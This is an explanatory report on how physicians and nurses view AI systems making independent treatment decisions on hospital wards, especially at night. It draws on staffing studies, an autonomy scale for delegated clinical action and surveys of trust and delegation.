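# Clinician and nurse attitudes toward AI systems taking independent decisions in inpatient care

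## Who decides on a hospital ward, and what it means for an AI to decide alone

Inpatient care is the treatment of people who stay in hospital overnight or longer. Usually a physician orders a treatment and a nurse gives it. Software has long provided decision support, informing or recommending while a clinician decides and acts. Newer AI systems can also write an order, send it and follow up on the result. They can therefore make independent (or autonomous) decisions, which the system carries out, or has a nurse carry out, without a clinician approving that particular case.

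Researchers have often surveyed and interviewed physicians and nurses about clinical AI. Most of these studies concern decision support, and few cover an AI acting alone on a ward. Hospitals already let people other than the responsible physician make many decisions, and knowing this helps to make sense of the answers.

### Who decides by day and by night

An attending physician (in Britain, a consultant) has overall responsibility for each patient. In teaching hospitals, residents, who are qualified doctors still training in a specialty, do much of the daily ordering. Nurses take observations, give drugs and are usually the first to notice that something is wrong.

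Most of the physicians go home in the evening. A resident who stays to cover the ward is "on call". In the traditional North American system, call runs from about 5 or 6 p.m. until the next morning, according to *Scheduling in the context of resident duty hour reform*. The resident may also cross-cover, which means looking after other services' patients, whom they know less well. *Variation in Case Exposure During Internal Medicine Residency* describes University of Toronto teaching hospitals where no internal medicine attending physician is in the building during overnight call. A senior resident there has final responsibility for the patients and can phone an attending for help.

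These thinly staffed hours make up most of the year. *A survey-based cross-sectional study of doctors' expectations and experiences of non-technical skills* reports that 75% of the year falls outside nine to five, Monday to Friday, and that a skeleton crew of junior doctors, nurses and support workers covers this time in Britain. Under the older British arrangement described in *Hospital at night*, nurses called the most junior doctor first, senior doctors heard of a problem only if the junior thought it necessary, and poor outcomes often began at this stage.

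*Appropriate Medical Staffing Improves Patient Safety, Training and Doctor Wellbeing* (Hunter, Thorne and colleagues, 2022) describes nights at a hospital in Taunton, England, when one surgical trainee covered six specialties: general surgery, urology, vascular surgery, orthopaedics, spinal surgery and ear, nose and throat. A first-year doctor helped, and the specialists were off site. Twelve doctors who had worked these shifts answered a survey, and all said they had felt unsafe. The hospital then recruited 17 more doctors. Hunter and colleagues report that "immediate safety concerns", a formal category of complaint, fell from 18 in 29 months to 9 in 12 months, so the overall monthly rate did not fall. Overnight complaints did become less frequent, falling from 11 to 2 over the same periods. One of those two came from a night when last-minute sickness left no doctor on duty.

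In this report, physicians are "unavailable", as they were that night, when none can assess the patient or answer before the decision has to be made, whether because they are off site, busy or out of contact. Nurses can be scarce too. In three hospitals on the Kenyan coast, nurses commonly worked afternoon and night shifts with only students to help, and *General ward nurses detection and response to clinical deterioration in three hospitals* quotes one who sometimes cared for 45 patients. Nurses working alone sometimes learned from relatives that a patient was getting worse.

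### What a nurse can do before a physician comes

Hospitals have two main ways of coping with the gap. One is the standing order, which gives nurses written permission in advance to give a treatment, such as potassium replacement, when stated criteria are met. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2015) lets hospitals use standing orders only if the medical staff and the nursing and pharmacy leadership have approved them, the orders follow recognised guidelines, and the same people review them regularly. The American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) also lists clear criteria for starting treatment and a prompt signature from a responsible practitioner, who can sign after the patient has had the treatment.

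Nurses in intensive care can have wide latitude to make decisions. Haji Assa, Alharthi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 nurses at three Saudi hospitals for *Exploring Nurses’ Experiences of Autonomy in Intensive Care Units*. Some described correcting electrolytes (blood salts such as potassium) and raising, lowering or stopping norepinephrine, a drug that supports blood pressure, without asking a doctor. The norepinephrine infusion was already running, and adjusting one is a smaller step than starting it. These nurses also had monitoring that an ordinary ward lacks.

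The other way of coping is a structured call for help. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the registered nurse decides whether to call anyone for a score of 1 to 4. At 5, the nurse must immediately tell the medical team and request an urgent assessment. At 7 or more, the College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) requires responders with critical care skills, including airway management. For urgent calls, the College expects an assessment within 30 minutes, and a senior review within 60 if the patient has not improved.

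Many hospitals keep a rapid response team for such calls, typically critical care doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists on duty around the clock. *We Don’t Want to Cry Wolf*, a study of the nurses who summon these teams, links the teams to fewer deaths and cardiac arrests, and late calls to longer stays and higher mortality.

The effect of the thin staffing on patients is less clear. Fávero, Rischini and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of day-night and weekday-weekend differences on rapid response team performance*, cite British audit data in which crude survival after a cardiac arrest in hospital was worse at night and at weekends. In their own Brazilian hospital, where the same kind of team attended all 387 arrests they studied, they found no difference between day and night. The odds of restoring a pulse were about twice as high on weekdays as at weekends. Survival to discharge did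 not differ, but only 22 patients survived, too few to show much. Fávero and colleagues suspect that staff notice deterioration later at weekends because there are fewer of them on the wards. Patients and clinicians in the English study *Quality and safety of in-hospital care for acute medical patients at weekends* shared this worry, especially about patients whom nobody had thought acutely ill.

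### Three decisions at 3 a.m.

Suppose it is 3 a.m. on a surgical ward with one nurse. The physician covering the ward and the rapid response team are both at an emergency elsewhere in the hospital. An AI system receives every vital sign and laboratory result. Three patients need a decision.

The first patient, two days after bowel surgery, has a potassium of 3.1 mmol/L, somewhat below normal. Low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, but so can high potassium, which is a particular risk if the kidneys are failing. The second patient takes a tablet for high blood pressure, but his systolic pressure (the upper figure) is now only 98, and the next tablet is due at 6 a.m. The third has a systolic pressure of 78, a pulse of 118 and a breathing rate of 22, which together score 7 on NEWS, and intravenous fluid has not helped. Norepinephrine would probably raise his blood pressure, but if he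 is bleeding internally, the bleeding would continue even as his readings improved.

A decision is minor if it is routine, easily reversed and unlikely to cause serious harm if wrong, and major if it is hard to reverse or could cause serious harm. The potassium decision seems minor and the norepinephrine decision major, though studies differ on which decisions they count as major.

### Five levels, and the step that matters

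In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a scale for what an AI system may do. It runs from informational support (A0) through advisory decision support (A1), human-confirmed execution (A2) and bounded delegated action (A3) to adaptive autonomous management (A4). They grade a task and an action within a particular workflow rather than a product, so one system could be at A3 for potassium and A1 for norepinephrine on the same ward.

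Applied to the three patients, the levels look roughly like this:

| Level | Low potassium | Blood pressure tablet | Norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, information | The screen marks the result as low | The screen shows the falling pressure beside the drug chart | The screen shows a NEWS of 7 |
| A1, advice | The system recommends a dose and a time for the next test | The system recommends skipping the 6 a.m. dose | The system recommends the drug and an urgent call |
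| A2, human-confirmed execution | The system writes the order, and a clinician with authority approves it for this patient | The system prepares the hold, and a clinician approves it | The system prepares the order and starting rate, and nothing runs until a physician approves |
| A3, bounded delegated action | The system issues the order because the potassium and kidney results fall within limits the hospital has set | The system holds the dose under a preset pressure limit and tells the nurse | The system orders a fixed starting rate under preset criteria and keeps calling for a physician |
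| A4, adaptive autonomous management | The system runs potassium treatment all night and revises its own plan | The system reworks the patient's blood pressure treatment from day to day | The system starts, adjusts and stops the drug, and changes its approach as the patient responds |

Level A1 is familiar from potassium dosing. At two intensive care units in the mid-2000s, physicians set each patient's potassium dose in the morning, but for 30% of patients, nurses had to consult them in the evening and at night, according to *Implementation and evaluation of a nurse-centered computerized potassium regulation protocol*. The hospital then introduced a program that calculates how fast to give potassium and when to take the next blood sample. A nurse or physician can overrule it at any time, according to *The relationship between serum potassium, potassium variability and in-hospital mortality*.

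From A3 upward, the system can act without anyone approving the individual case. Liu and Liu call the line between A2 and A3 the delegation boundary. Delegation means giving an AI system standing permission to take a defined kind of decision within set limits. Outside those limits the system should escalate, which means stopping and passing the case to a clinician. Up to A2, treatment depends on a person with authority being free to look, so at 3 a.m. the third patient's order sits in a queue even though it is perfectly prepared. A3 is the lowest level at which treatment could start without such a person, and at which a wrong order could reach a patient without anyone having judged it.

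An A3 system resembles a standing order, since in both cases senior staff agree the criteria in advance and no physician approves the individual treatment beforehand. With a standing order, though, a nurse still looks at the patient and decides whether the criteria really fit. At A3 the software makes that judgment, even if a nurse then hangs the bag. (Some closed-loop devices, such as ventilators that change their own settings, do without the nurse's hands as well.)

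The boundary also depends on what the nurse has authority to do. If a standing order already allows her to replace potassium, her approval of the AI's order is a real authorisation, and the arrangement is A2. She has no authority to start norepinephrine on a ward, so her pressing "confirm" would not make that order A2. A physician at home could properly approve it by telephone, which might close some of the night-time gap without any delegation.

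A clinician can also approve a decision without really reviewing it. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law on November 24, 2026 that separates systems that wait for a clinician from systems that act first under an approved written protocol. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports, the draft requires "meaningful review" to cover the specific output for the specific patient before the output takes effect. This excludes checking a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that the system ran, and letting an order go ahead unless the clinician stops it. It also excludes review by someone with too many outputs, too little time or too little information. By that standard, a surgeon who taps "approve" on a phone in the middle of an emergency has probably not reviewed anything, and a system classified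 as A2 is working as A3.

Liu and Liu's scale is a proposal, and they say others still have to test whether independent raters would classify the same system alike. But several other writers place the important step at about the same point. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places it where advice turns into delegated execution, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, treats drafting orders for approval and placing them autonomously as different levels of agency. In the interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses made a similar distinction between consulting an AI and handing part of the work to it, although the interviewers' briefing had not mentioned it. The participants were discussing clinical work in general, not a ward at night.

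An AI system can be allowed to decide alone in some cases but not others. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI act alone on a defined subset of cases and support clinicians on the rest. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends sorting actions by risk into those that run automatically, those that need a clinician's confirmation and those that the system must escalate. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and think that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

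### Attitude, trust, reliance and acceptability

Studies of clinicians' opinions measure several things, sometimes under the same name. The broadest is attitude, meaning how favourably a clinician regards clinical AI or some use of it. Trust is a clinician's stated willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would matter.

Clinicians rely on a system when they act on its output, whether or not they say they trust it. A nurse who says she distrusts the potassium program but gives every dose it recommends is relying on it. If she follows it even when it is wrong, she is showing automation bias.

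Finding a use of AI acceptable means judging it permissible, which differs from wanting it or trusting it. A physician might accept the system withholding the 6 a.m. tablet when nobody is free, but much prefer that a colleague do it. Another might completely trust the system's assessment of the third patient, but still think no machine should start the norepinephrine.

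## Trust in clinical AI: what clinicians say and what they do

Most physicians who answer surveys about clinical AI favour it, but this does not show that they would let it make decisions. Trust drops when the question is about unstable patients, and in one small test almost nobody preferred a system that acts before notifying the clinician.

### Large majorities in favour

*Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed physicians with intensive care experience. *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (Theilen, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) reports an international survey in which 78% of respondents worked in Europe. Two other surveys covered US physicians across specialties. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues)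 surveyed physicians at teaching institutions, and the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is the third round of a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA).

| Survey | Dates | Who answered | Question | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giebel and colleagues | August to October 2024 | 620 of 7,475 people contacted (8.3%), of whom 445 met the criteria for analysis | "I am positive about the use of AI in a medical context" | 80.6% |
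| Theilen and colleagues | January to July 2023 | 510 people; 38,989 received an email, but the link was also public | "I would be willing to use an AI-based DSS in the clinical setting" (DSS means decision support system) | 94.7% |
| Ratnaparkhi and colleagues | January to November 2023 | 941 people; response rate unknown, though 645 of 4,405 residency programmes confirmed passing the survey on | Whether they would use AI if their workplace permitted it | 81.9% of the 795 asked |
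| AMA | January to February 2026 | 1,692 people | Whether AI gives an advantage in caring for patients | Over 75% |

These questions are easy to agree with. A physician could honestly be positive about AI "in a medical context" because it reads scans well, and still oppose every independent decision by a machine. The German answers hint at such a physician. Besides wanting AI results to be comprehensible, 87.3% agreed that objective values are not always enough for a medical decision. A system that replaces potassium on its own works from little else. (A physician could of course agree with "not always" and consider potassium one of the exceptions.)

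The German physicians were also more willing to accept AI than to choose it. Giebel and colleagues asked them to rate 12 statements about AI in general, taken from a standard questionnaire, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The physicians clearly disagreed with "I would rather avoid technologies that are based on AI" (average 1.78), but were close to neutral on "I would rather choose a technology with AI than one without it" (average 3.17).

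The international survey covered a case closer to independent decision-making. Theilen and colleagues asked whether respondents would accept an AI system that adjusts ventilator settings automatically, and 79.4% said they would. That is about 15 percentage points fewer than would use decision support, but still a large majority.

These results may not carry over fully to a ward. Respondents were most familiar with closed-loop ventilation, which 68.2% had come across, compared with 13.3% for decision support systems. Patients on ventilators also usually have staff and monitors close by. The percentages include people who only "somewhat" agreed. For decision support, about 74.5% agreed or strongly agreed, and another fifth agreed somewhat.

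The US academic physicians were more willing to use AI for some tasks than for others. Ratnaparkhi and colleagues asked the 651 who would use AI what they would use it for. Most (78.8%) chose estimating patients' risk, and 54.1% chose analysing images. Only 44.5% chose clinical decision-making. That is 290 people, or just over a third of the 795 asked about using AI at all. Surgical decision-making came last, at 15.1%, and even among surgeons only 28.8% chose it. Of the full sample of 941, 78.9% had reservations about clinical errors made by AI.

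By early 2026, over 80% of American physicians in the AMA survey used AI professionally, double the share in 2023, and the average number of uses had risen from 1.1 to 2.3. Most of this use was for paperwork and summarising. Nearly 40% had AI summarise research and standards of care, which may well influence treatment. But the users also include physicians who only have AI write notes and have not relied on it for any clinical decision. Doubts remained despite wider use, with 40% as concerned about AI as they were excited and 88% at least mildly concerned about losing skills.

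A Gallup survey's figure for clinicians does not support the November 2026 headline *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026). *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, provided a clinician could review and override them. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) gives the clinician figure as 36%, but this is the share of primary care clinicians who believed that their patients were comfortable. Clinicians themselves may be more or less comfortable than they expect their patients to be. The figure also comes from primary care, where clinicians do not face the problem of unstaffed wards at night.

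### Trust drops once the patient is unstable

The clearest evidence that trust depends on the patient comes from a small study at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians between February and April 2025. Thirty-nine worked in intensive care, 13 in emergency departments and only five in other settings, including the general ward. Twelve were nurses, and most of the others were physicians or advanced practice providers (nurse practitioners and physician assistants). The study covered only decision support.

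Each clinician rated how far they would trust an AI's recommendations for four kinds of patient:

| Patient | Somewhat or strongly trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% (43 of 57) | 63% to 85% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% (27 of 57) | 35% to 60% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% (25 of 57) | 32% to 57% |
| In the emergency department, cause not yet known | 44% (25 of 57) | 32% to 57% |

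The sample was small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the same clinicians answered all four questions, and the gap between the stable patient and each of the others was much too large to be due to chance. The three lower figures did not differ significantly from one another, so trust seems to have dropped in one step rather than gradually as patients got sicker. Strong distrust was rare, though it rose from 2% for the stable patient to 7% for the deteriorating one and 12% for the one in intensive care.

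In the 3 a.m. example, the man with low potassium is probably a stable ward patient, while the man with a systolic pressure of 78 is deteriorating. If the Emory clinicians are typical, about three quarters of clinicians would trust an AI's advice on the first patient and about half would trust it on the second. Darla and colleagues did not ask here how many would let the AI act in either case, so those figures are unknown, but they are probably no higher.

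They attribute the drop to a belief that sicker patients need more human judgment. In the 11 interviews accompanying the survey, one nurse put her trust in AI at 50% and still worked through the reasoning herself. Unreliable data is another possible reason. An emergency physician complained of "a lot of garbage" among recorded vital signs, and a false reading could do more harm when a patient's treatment is changing by the hour.

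The four survey questions varied only how ill the patient was and did not specify what the AI was recommending. A decision can be more or less serious than the patient's illness, since a critically ill patient may need a routine dose of potassium and a stable one may face a risky operation.

A second part of the study varied the decision and found the opposite pattern. Darla and colleagues took three physicians and two advanced practice providers through the case of a 54-year-old man in septic shock, a collapse of the circulation caused by infection. The five were sceptical of AI advice on the first fluids and, in an uncomplicated case, on the choice of antibiotic. They were more open to it on the later, harder decisions: how much more fluid to give, which drug to use to support blood pressure, and whether to add steroids. They often added that they would first have to trust the data.

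These answers may be consistent with each other. A physician who has a protocol for the first hour of sepsis does not need an AI system to repeat it, but may welcome a second opinion on decisions the protocol does not cover. Physicians can want advice on a hard decision and still refuse to let the system make it. If they were to delegate decisions, they could easily start with the protocol-driven steps instead. Five people are too few to establish any of this, and the researchers used their own judgment to place the answers on a scale from sceptical to receptive.

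The survey also let clinicians choose any number of possible uses from a list. Of the 57 clinicians, 41 wanted help choosing antibiotics. Only 18 wanted help managing vasopressors, the group of drugs that includes norepinephrine, making this the least popular of the seven uses that Darla and colleagues report.

### What physicians do with the advice

Clinicians' stated trust in AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it, so some researchers give them AI advice and observe what they do. In an influential early experiment, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), by Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 24 intensive care clinicians made treatment decisions for real past sepsis cases using an AI that recommended treatments. Explanations generally raised the clinicians' confidence in the system, but greater confidence did not reliably lead them to follow its recommendations. Some ignored the advice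 and some followed it, but they often accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another, which the researchers call negotiation. A clinician might, for example, give the fluid now and hold back the vasopressor for an hour.

The AI in that experiment predates today's systems, but negotiation still matters for delegation. Physicians can negotiate at levels up to human-confirmed execution (A2 on Liu and Liu's scale). Under bounded delegated action (A3), the system carries out its whole recommendation, including the part a physician would have put off.

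Clinicians can also follow AI advice too readily. In a randomised trial (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT that they could consult or ignore. For one group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with unaltered advice, even though all the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its output critically. Both groups received AI advice, so the trial shows the harm done by wrong advice but not whether physicians do better with AI than without it.

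*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) examined what makes AI advice persuasive. Three US physicians judged answers from three AI systems to 315 cases with medical images, taken from sources such as examinations and textbooks. They did not know which system had produced each answer. The first was OpenAI's o3, which could search the literature, examine images and use clinical calculators, and which displayed these steps. The second was o3 with its tools switched off, and the third was the older GPT-4o. "Agentic" refers to the use of these tools. The systems gave advice but did not act on any patient.

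Tools could change which drug a model recommended, as in the case of a young woman with poorly controlled asthma and a pulse of 194. The model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first drug for her heart rhythm. The model with tools also considered adenosine first, but it looked up whether the drug was safe in asthma, found guidance against it and switched to verapamil, the reference answer.

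The physicians preferred the reasoning of the model with tools in 84.1% of all cases and 89.6% of treatment cases. But when they ranked the three final answers by willingness to adopt them, they put this model's answer first in only 48.9% of cases. They most often trusted its reasoning because it cited literature and guidelines. When they rejected its reasoning, the most common reason was that it kept returning to the same points.

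The model was right in only 34.9% of the cases. Models have improved a great deal since Yan and colleagues collected the answers in June 2025, so that figure has little bearing on current systems. The more lasting finding is that the physicians ranked 49 of the 205 wrong answers (23.9%) first, which Yan and colleagues class as over-reliance.

That is probably too harsh, because the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all three were wrong. Ranking at random would have put about a third of the wrong answers first. They also ranked 105 of the model's 110 correct answers first. The three physicians were stating preferences among answers to examination cases, and nobody knows whether they would have acted on them. Still, about a third of the answers they ranked first were wrong, so visible sources and careful-looking steps did not guarantee that a physician would catch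 an error.

Clinicians themselves worry about over-reliance on AI. In the Emory survey, 79% agreed that relying too much on AI endangers patients, and 81.4% of Theilen and colleagues' respondents feared that staff would come to accept AI recommendations without reflection. The trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that this worry is justified. Its physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, so a clinician's approval may be a weak safeguard even without the time pressure of a night shift. But AI orders are no safer without that approval, and a clinician who worries about over-reliance may reasonably conclude that the AI should do less.

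### Who answered, and what they were picturing

All the surveys relied on volunteers, and few of the people approached took part. At most 1.3% of the people on the international survey's email list completed it. Theilen and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have attracted people already interested in AI. People with a grievance against AI may also be more likely to respond, so the size of the bias is unknown, though it probably favours AI.

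The German sample has a more specific flaw, in that senior or chief physicians made up 92.1% of it. Giebel and colleagues cite national figures of 7.7% to 16.6%, depending on the specialty. Nearly four fifths of the sample were over 50, and 81.8% were men. It therefore mostly represents the people who decide what a hospital buys and includes few of the residents who cover wards at night.

Residents may be more willing than attending physicians to use AI. They made up 59.2% of Ratnaparkhi and colleagues' sample, and 84.6% of the residents asked would use AI, compared with 77.7% of attending physicians. Willingness to use decision support also fell slightly with age in the international survey. The German survey found no clear effect of age, but it had only 30 respondents aged 40 or under. Nurses are even less well represented, as only 23 of the 510 respondents in the international survey were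 non-physicians of any kind.

Many respondents had little experience with AI. Only 22.9% of the German physicians had knowingly used it at work, and 39% of the Emory clinicians had used it in practice. The German physicians who had used it were somewhat more favourable. Using AI may make physicians more favourable, or those who already like it may try it sooner, and Giebel and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. At Emory, experience made no detectable difference to trust in AI for stable patients, but with 57 people the study could have detected only a very large difference.

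The surveys also go out of date quickly. When Theilen and colleagues asked in 2023 which AI applications people had encountered, only two respondents mentioned generative AI such as ChatGPT. The others were thinking of ventilators and programs that predict low blood pressure. By the time the paper came out in July 2026, AI systems could do far more than the respondents had in mind. Opinion may have moved in either direction since the survey.

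Almost all the questions were hypothetical, and respondents faced no consequences for saying they would use a system. The Emory clinicians rated their trust without seeing a recommendation or a patient whom a bad one might harm. The main questions also left out the circumstances that would matter most on a ward at night, such as whether a physician was free, how long the patient could wait and whether anyone could reverse the decision. A clinician might distrust AI in general but still prefer it to a two-hour wait, or might like it while assuming that a colleague is checking its decisions.

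Few of the items separate advice from action, which is the most serious weakness for the question of delegation. A physician who tells Ratnaparkhi and colleagues that she would use AI for "clinical decision-making" may be picturing a second opinion, a draft order or a system that treats the patient by itself, so her answer could mean anything from A1 to A4.

One exercise in the Emory study did separate them, for a single change of treatment. Darla and colleagues showed their 11 interviewees, six of them nurses, two versions of an alert about replacing ordinary intravenous saline with a balanced solution, whose salts are closer to those of blood. The first version, a case of human-confirmed execution, recommended the change and offered accept and reject buttons. The second, which is close to bounded delegated action, notified clinicians that the system had already ordered the new fluid, and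 anyone who disagreed had to cancel the order by hand.

Ten of the 11 preferred the first version. This is surprising if one expects clinicians to delegate small decisions readily, since switching fluids is a fairly modest step. But the two versions also differed in wording, everyone saw them in the same order, and the interviewees were not asked about nights when no physician could press the button. Several of the researchers were also running the trial that the alert came from. Darla and colleagues add that clinicians may miss or put off optional alerts when they are busy, so the version they prefer could change fewer treatments than the other.

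## Minor and major decisions: where clinicians draw the line

Nearly all the Emory interviewees wanted to approve even a change of intravenous fluid, so clinicians may regard fewer decisions as minor than an outsider would. In most of the research, clinicians are happy to leave paperwork to an AI system, and some would let it continue a treatment a clinician has already chosen. Hardly any US prescribers in a 2026 survey would let it start a new drug, even a low-risk one, without sign-off. For decisions between paperwork and new drugs, the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

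### What makes a decision minor

A decision can seem minor for at least five reasons: a mistake would do little harm, someone could undo it, staff make the decision every day, the right answer is clear, or the patient has no complicating illness. These often go together, but not always. In the 3 a.m. example, they come apart as soon as the first patient's kidneys are failing:

| | Potassium, healthy kidneys | Potassium, failing kidneys | Skipping the blood pressure tablet | Starting norepinephrine |
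|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | Small at a usual dose | Possibly a fatal heart rhythm | Usually small for one dose | Possibly fatal |
| Can staff undo it? | Mostly, as the kidneys clear the excess | Not easily | Yes, by giving the tablet later | They can stop the drug, but not recover lost time |
| Routine? | Yes | The order looks the same | Yes | In intensive care, but not on a ward |
| Is the answer clear? | Usually | Less so | Fairly, though not why the pressure fell | No, he may be bleeding |
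| Complex patient? | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

Judging decisions by their reversibility gives the oddest results. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes of being stopped, so in a narrow sense it is easier to undo than a tablet the patient has swallowed. But if the third patient is bleeding, the drug can hide this by improving his blood pressure for an hour, and stopping it does not recover the time lost for treating him.

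Hospitals that let nurses replace potassium on their own set a limit based on kidney function. *Safety of a Nurse-Driven Standardized Potassium Replacement Protocol in Critically Ill Patients* (Conley, Rich and Montero, 2021) describes a protocol that covers patients whose creatinine, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail, is 2 mg/dL or less. Above that, a prescriber has to order the potassium. Augusta University's *Adult Electrolyte Replacement Protocol* has the same limit and also excludes patients who weigh under 50 kg or have passed less than 30 mL of urine an hour for over four hours. The *Nurse-Managed Electrolyte Protocol* at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee instead excludes patients whose kidneys filter less than 20 mL of blood a minute. It also excludes patients on dialysis and those with any of several conditions that can upset potassium levels, such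 as crush injuries.

These limits differ. A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 2.4 mg/dL has an estimated filtration rate of about 30 mL a minute. A nurse following the Augusta protocol could not replace his potassium without a prescriber, but a nurse following the Vanderbilt protocol could, if nothing else ruled him out. The same order is therefore minor in one hospital but not in the other.

Routineness is probably the weakest guide to whether a decision is minor. *Examination of Electrolyte Replacements in the ICU Utilizing MIMIC-III Dataset* found that orders for potassium, phosphate and magnesium in intensive care peaked at about 7 a.m. and again at about 6 p.m. The peaks matched shift changes more closely than anything about the patients, which suggests that staff order some of these replacements out of habit. A frequent order is therefore not necessarily a carefully considered one,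 though the study did not examine whether patients came to harm.

Two recent proposals for governing clinical AI classify risk differently. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, would have hospitals grade each task by how much harm an error could do, how reversible and urgent the action is, how uncertain the answer is, and whether bias could distort it. A task moves to a stricter level if the patient becomes unstable or data are missing. *From Algorithm to Bedside* instead puts autonomous prescribing of any drug in a "red zone" that hospitals should avoid without formal evidence and governance.

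The graded approach fits potassium better because the danger depends on the patient's kidney function as much as on the drug, but a blanket rule is easier to remember and to enforce at night. In practice the two may not differ much, since Pan and colleagues' examples of conditional delegation are scheduling, reminders and sorting stable outpatients. None of these is a drug treatment, and a warning about a dose in kidney disease goes to a clinician.

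### Some support for low-risk refills and almost none for new drugs

The survey that asks most directly about independent decisions is by LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*. It covered 136 US clinicians with authority to prescribe: 102 physicians, 30 nurse practitioners and four physician assistants. They said whether they would oppose or support AI agents "operating as prescribers without requiring clinician sign-off", or were neutral. They answered for refills and new prescriptions, for low-risk and high-risk drugs, and for patients who were or were not medically complex. The share in support was:

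| Prescription | Patient not medically complex | Medically complex patient |
|---|---|---|
| Refill of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
| Refill of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription for a low-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription for a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |

More than 83% were opposed in every case outside the top row. Even in the top row, there were only about 32 supporters for the simpler patients and 19 for the complex ones.

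Low risk was clearly not enough for these clinicians. Changing a low-risk refill to a low-risk new prescription removed most of the support, and so did changing the drug to a high-risk one. Making the patient complex removed less than half of it. What seems to matter about a refill is that a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, and that the patient has taken it. The AI system only has to judge that nothing important has changed. That makes prior human choice a sixth property of a minor decision, one that the usual talk of risk leaves out. (LaRocco and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so this is an inference from the pattern.)

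A refill is not always trivial either. One respondent pointed out that prescribers use refill requests to keep track of when patients are due to be seen, and that a system that handled the requests without notifying the prescriber would remove that check.

Based on these answers, almost none of the respondents would let an AI system treat the first patient at 3 a.m. His potassium is a new prescription, and new prescriptions had almost no support, whether or not the drug counted as low-risk. Norepinephrine for the third patient is also a new prescription, for a high-risk drug in a complex patient. The survey did not ask about skipping a dose, as in the second patient's case. Holding a tablet changes a treatment that someone else chose, and a clinician could reasonably see it as closer to a refill or to a new order.

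But the survey was not about hospital wards at night. Outpatient clinics handle most refills, and the questions did not mention whether a physician was available. Respondents came mostly from one university-associated hospital system. Only four worked in critical care and three in emergency medicine, and the only nurses were nurse practitioners. LaRocco and colleagues think their results are probably somewhat skewed towards negative views, because the topic is polarising and people with strong views may be more likely to respond.

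The questionnaire also did not define "low-risk", "high-risk" or "medically complex", so a surgeon and a paediatrician could both oppose new low-risk prescriptions while picturing different drugs. Respondents answered these questions before reading about systems that escalate uncertain cases, a feature most of them then called essential. Support for a system with that feature might be higher than 5%, but it probably would not reach a majority.

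### A much friendlier answer from Portugal

An older survey seems to contradict all this. Pedro, Dias and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, asked 1,013 Portuguese physicians which procedures "can be delegated to an AI tool". They collected the answers in September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Respondents used a six-point scale with no neutral option, and the top three points counted as agreement:

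| Task | Would delegate |
|---|---|
| Measuring heart rate or blood pressure | 92.2% |
| Recommending treatment once a doctor has confirmed the diagnosis | 70.2% |
| Renewing a doctor's earlier prescription | 62.2% |
| Reporting on scans | 55.8% |
| Listing possible diagnoses from symptoms and tests | 55.2% |
| Asking about symptoms and organising them | 45.9% |
| Ordering tests | 34.8% |
| Taking the patient's history | 25.3% |

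A majority of physicians (62.2%) would delegate prescription renewals to AI, but 65.2% opposed delegating test orders. Possible harm doesn't explain the difference, since most tests are safer than most drugs. Nor does the need for judgment, since a majority would also delegate the list of possible diagnoses. Pedro and colleagues suggest that physicians see AI as a valuable assistant or reviewer rather than a substitute, and that history-taking depends on direct communication with the patient. The first suggestion fits the table fairly well, because a doctor still has the last word when AI recommends treatment, but not when it orders a test.

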